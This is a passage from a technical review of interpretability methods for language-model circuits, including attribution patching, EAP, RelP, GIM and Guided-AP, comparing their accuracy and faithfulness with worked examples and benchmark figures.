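More accurate estimates do not fully explain the better circuits either, because five-step scores only approximate the effects that exact patching measures, yet they do much better than patching in Qwen-2.5. Their CPR there is 1.76 against 1.21 on IOI and 1.33 against 0.85 on the colour questions. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the two methods are close, at 2.24 for five-step scores and 2.30 for patching. The patching figures come from Arad and colleagues and the five-step figures from a different source, but the two sources agree on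 EAP's CPR to within about 0.01 in all three cases, so a difference in the evaluation is an unlikely cause. The five-step scores probably differ from the true effects in a way that happens to improve the circuits.

The sources agree less on CMD. Zhang and Wang report a CMD of 0.04 for EAP on IOI in Qwen-2.5, while Arad and colleagues report 0.15. This was the only combination of task and model in which averaging seemed to bring a circuit much closer to the model's behaviour, and the gain may be partly due to the implementation.

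### Changing the backward pass

Relevance patching, or RelP, tries to get a better estimate from a single backward pass. Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025), in *RelP*, keep the activation difference but replace the gradient with a coefficient ρ:

$$\text{score}(n) = \big(n(x') - n(x)\big)^\top \rho_n.$$

Here n(x) and n(x′) are the activations of node n on the clean and corrupted prompts. The coefficient comes from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that starts with a network's output and divides it among the inputs of each layer in turn. To compute the coefficient, the program runs an ordinary backward pass but treats parts of the network as constants.

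| Operation | Rule |
|---|---|
| Layer normalisation | hold the scaling factor constant |
| GELU or SiLU activation function | hold the ratio of output to input constant |
| Attention | hold the attention weights constant |
| Product of two activations | halve the gradient |
| Linear layer | use the ordinary gradient, or a variant that reduces noise |

The cost is the same as for EAP.

RelP's rule for activation functions can correct saturation without interpolation. For M(a) = min(a, 1) with a clean activation of 2, the ratio of output to input is 0.5. Setting the activation to zero changes it by −2, and multiplying this change by the ratio gives −1, the exact effect. However, the ratio does not depend on the corrupted prompt. If the corrupted activation were 1, RelP would multiply the change of −1 by the same ratio and give −0.5, but the true effect would be 0.

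RelP also divides credit among inputs much as a joint path does. The next table shows the score several methods give one input of the earlier gates when both inputs go from 1 to 0. The last two rows use a single second-order step, treating the input either separately or together with the other input.

| Method | OR gate, min(a + b, 1) | AND gate, ab |
|---|---|---|
| Activation patching | 0 | −1 |
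| EAP | 0 | −1 |
| Joint path | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| RelP | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Second-order, separate | 0 | −1 |
| Second-order, together | 0 | −0.5 |

On 100 IOI prompts, RelP's scores correlate better with patching effects than EAP-style node scores do in eight models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen2-7B. The gains are largest in the residual stream and MLP outputs. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation rises from 0.006 to 0.956. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues also build sparse feature circuits for subject–verb agreement in Pythia-70M and find them about as faithful as circuits from integrated gradients. RelP needs one backward pass for this, whereas the integrated-gradients method of Marks and colleagues needs ten for each sparse autoencoder.

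RelP's attention rule holds the attention weights constant. Queries and keys affect the output only through those weights, so every edge into a query or key scores zero. In IOI, some heads matter because they change which name a later head attends to, and the rule would hide that effect. This makes RelP a riskier choice for edges between heads than for neurons or features.

The evidence is stronger for neurons, since Arora and colleagues used relevance propagation to find their sparse neuron circuits. But Li and Subramani found that RelP and EAP-IG choose largely different heads and MLPs for the same task, so RelP is not just a way to get EAP-IG's results with less compute.

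GIM, a method by Edin and colleagues, changes the backward pass of the softmax. Suppose a head attends equally to two tokens that carry the same information. If the attention score of one token falls, the softmax shifts weight to the other and the head's output stays the same. The gradient for each score is therefore zero, although the output depends on attending to at least one of the tokens. GIM removes the part of the gradient that represents this compensation and still takes only one backward pass.

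Zhang and Wang find that GIM estimates the effects of the most important heads worse than plain attribution patching in 12 of 13 combinations of model and task. On IOI in GPT-2 small, GIM's error is 55%, compared with 18% for attribution patching. In a separate test on Pythia-410M, GIM lowers the median error over all heads from 4.4% to 2.6%. It may therefore improve estimates for typical heads while worsening them for the most important ones.

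These figures come from the developers of a competing method, and they don't test GIM for its intended purpose, which Zhang and Wang note is finding faithful circuits rather than accurate component effects. Patching only one of the two tokens in the example would have no effect, so their comparison treats any credit given to that token as an error. But the same credit could keep a necessary token's contribution in a circuit. Their benchmark results don't include GIM, so they can't show whether this happens.

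### Paraphrases instead of corrupted prompts

*Beyond Patching* introduces a method that scores components without corrupted prompts. For each task, the method uses 100 examples with five paraphrases each. It computes the gradient of the task loss with respect to the model's weights and averages it over the paraphrases. For each layer, it then applies singular value decomposition, which finds the main directions in a set of vectors, to the attention-weight gradients and the MLP-weight gradients separately. It keeps enough directions to account for 95% of the squared singular values.

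A head scores highly if the gradients in its layer point in similar directions across examples and the head's weights account for a large share of the main directions. The method needs 500 gradients per task but no matched pairs, which can be hard to write for some behaviours.

In GPT-2 small, the method ranks heads about as well as EAP and EAP-IG do on six tasks. On IOI, its top ten heads all belong to the 26-head manual circuit, as do EAP-IG's. The main test measures how quickly performance changes as the highest-ranked heads are patched. It does not test whether a small set of edges can perform the task alone. The method scores whole heads and MLP weight matrices, so finding a circuit of edges still requires another way to score the connections.

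### Correcting scores with a few exact measurements

A researcher can also patch a small sample of components and use the errors to correct the rest. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, call this method Guided-AP. For one prompt, the program sorts the components into groups by the size of their first-order scores and patches a few from each group. It then adds the median error of this sample to every score it has not checked:

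$$\hat\Delta_i = \begin{cases}\text{exact effect of } i & \text{if patched},\\ \text{first-order score of } i + \text{median error} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

It spends the rest of its budget on patching the components with the largest scores.

This works only if the errors mostly have the same sign, because otherwise the median is close to zero. It also has to reduce the error more than using the whole budget to check large scores would. On MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, with 256 exact measurements per layer, Guided-AP lowered the average error by 17–26% compared with checking only the largest scores in the same running time.

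Errors also tend to recur across prompts for the same task, so the program can use calibration prompts to learn a separate correction for each component. On factual prompts, this reduced the error in average effects by 75–79% without patching anything on the prompts under study. Errors were 6 to 15 times larger when the exact measurements from the calibration prompts were used as the estimates, so the gain came from learning the errors in the first-order scores. Because calibration takes computation, the method saves computation overall only after a few thousand prompts.

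A lower average error does not necessarily produce a better circuit. Suppose three unpatched components have first-order scores of 0.50, 0.10 and 0.02, and true effects of 0.55, 0.14 and 0.07. Adding a median error of 0.05 to each score makes all three more accurate but does not change their order, so a rule that keeps the components with the highest signed scores makes the same choice among these three. Corrections for individual components can change the order, but Zhang and colleagues warn that accurate estimates of each component's separate effect do not guarantee a faithful circuit.

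### Matching the method to the target

A method can estimate patching effects more accurately than another and still find less faithful circuits, because patching changes one component at a time, while the faithfulness test corrupts everything outside the circuit. As the OR gate shows, joint-path scores and RelP can misestimate the effects of individual components and still be better for choosing a set of them. An average error also gives equal weight to thousands of weak components that never enter a small circuit.

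| Target | Suitable method | Reason | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact effect of a few components | activation patching | one forward pass each, with no approximation error | too slow for millions of components |
| Average effects over thousands of prompts | EAP-style scores with learned corrections | corrects recurring errors without patching every prompt | not a test of circuits |
| Faithful circuit | EAP-IG, or EAP-GP if time allows | joint paths credit redundant components; EAP-GP did better on most GPT-2 tests | EAP-GP takes almost five times as long |
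| Lowest cost for neurons or features | RelP | one backward pass, with a correction for saturation | can miss effects on attention weights |
| Lowest cost for edges between heads | EAP | one backward pass that covers queries and keys | can miss saturated edges |
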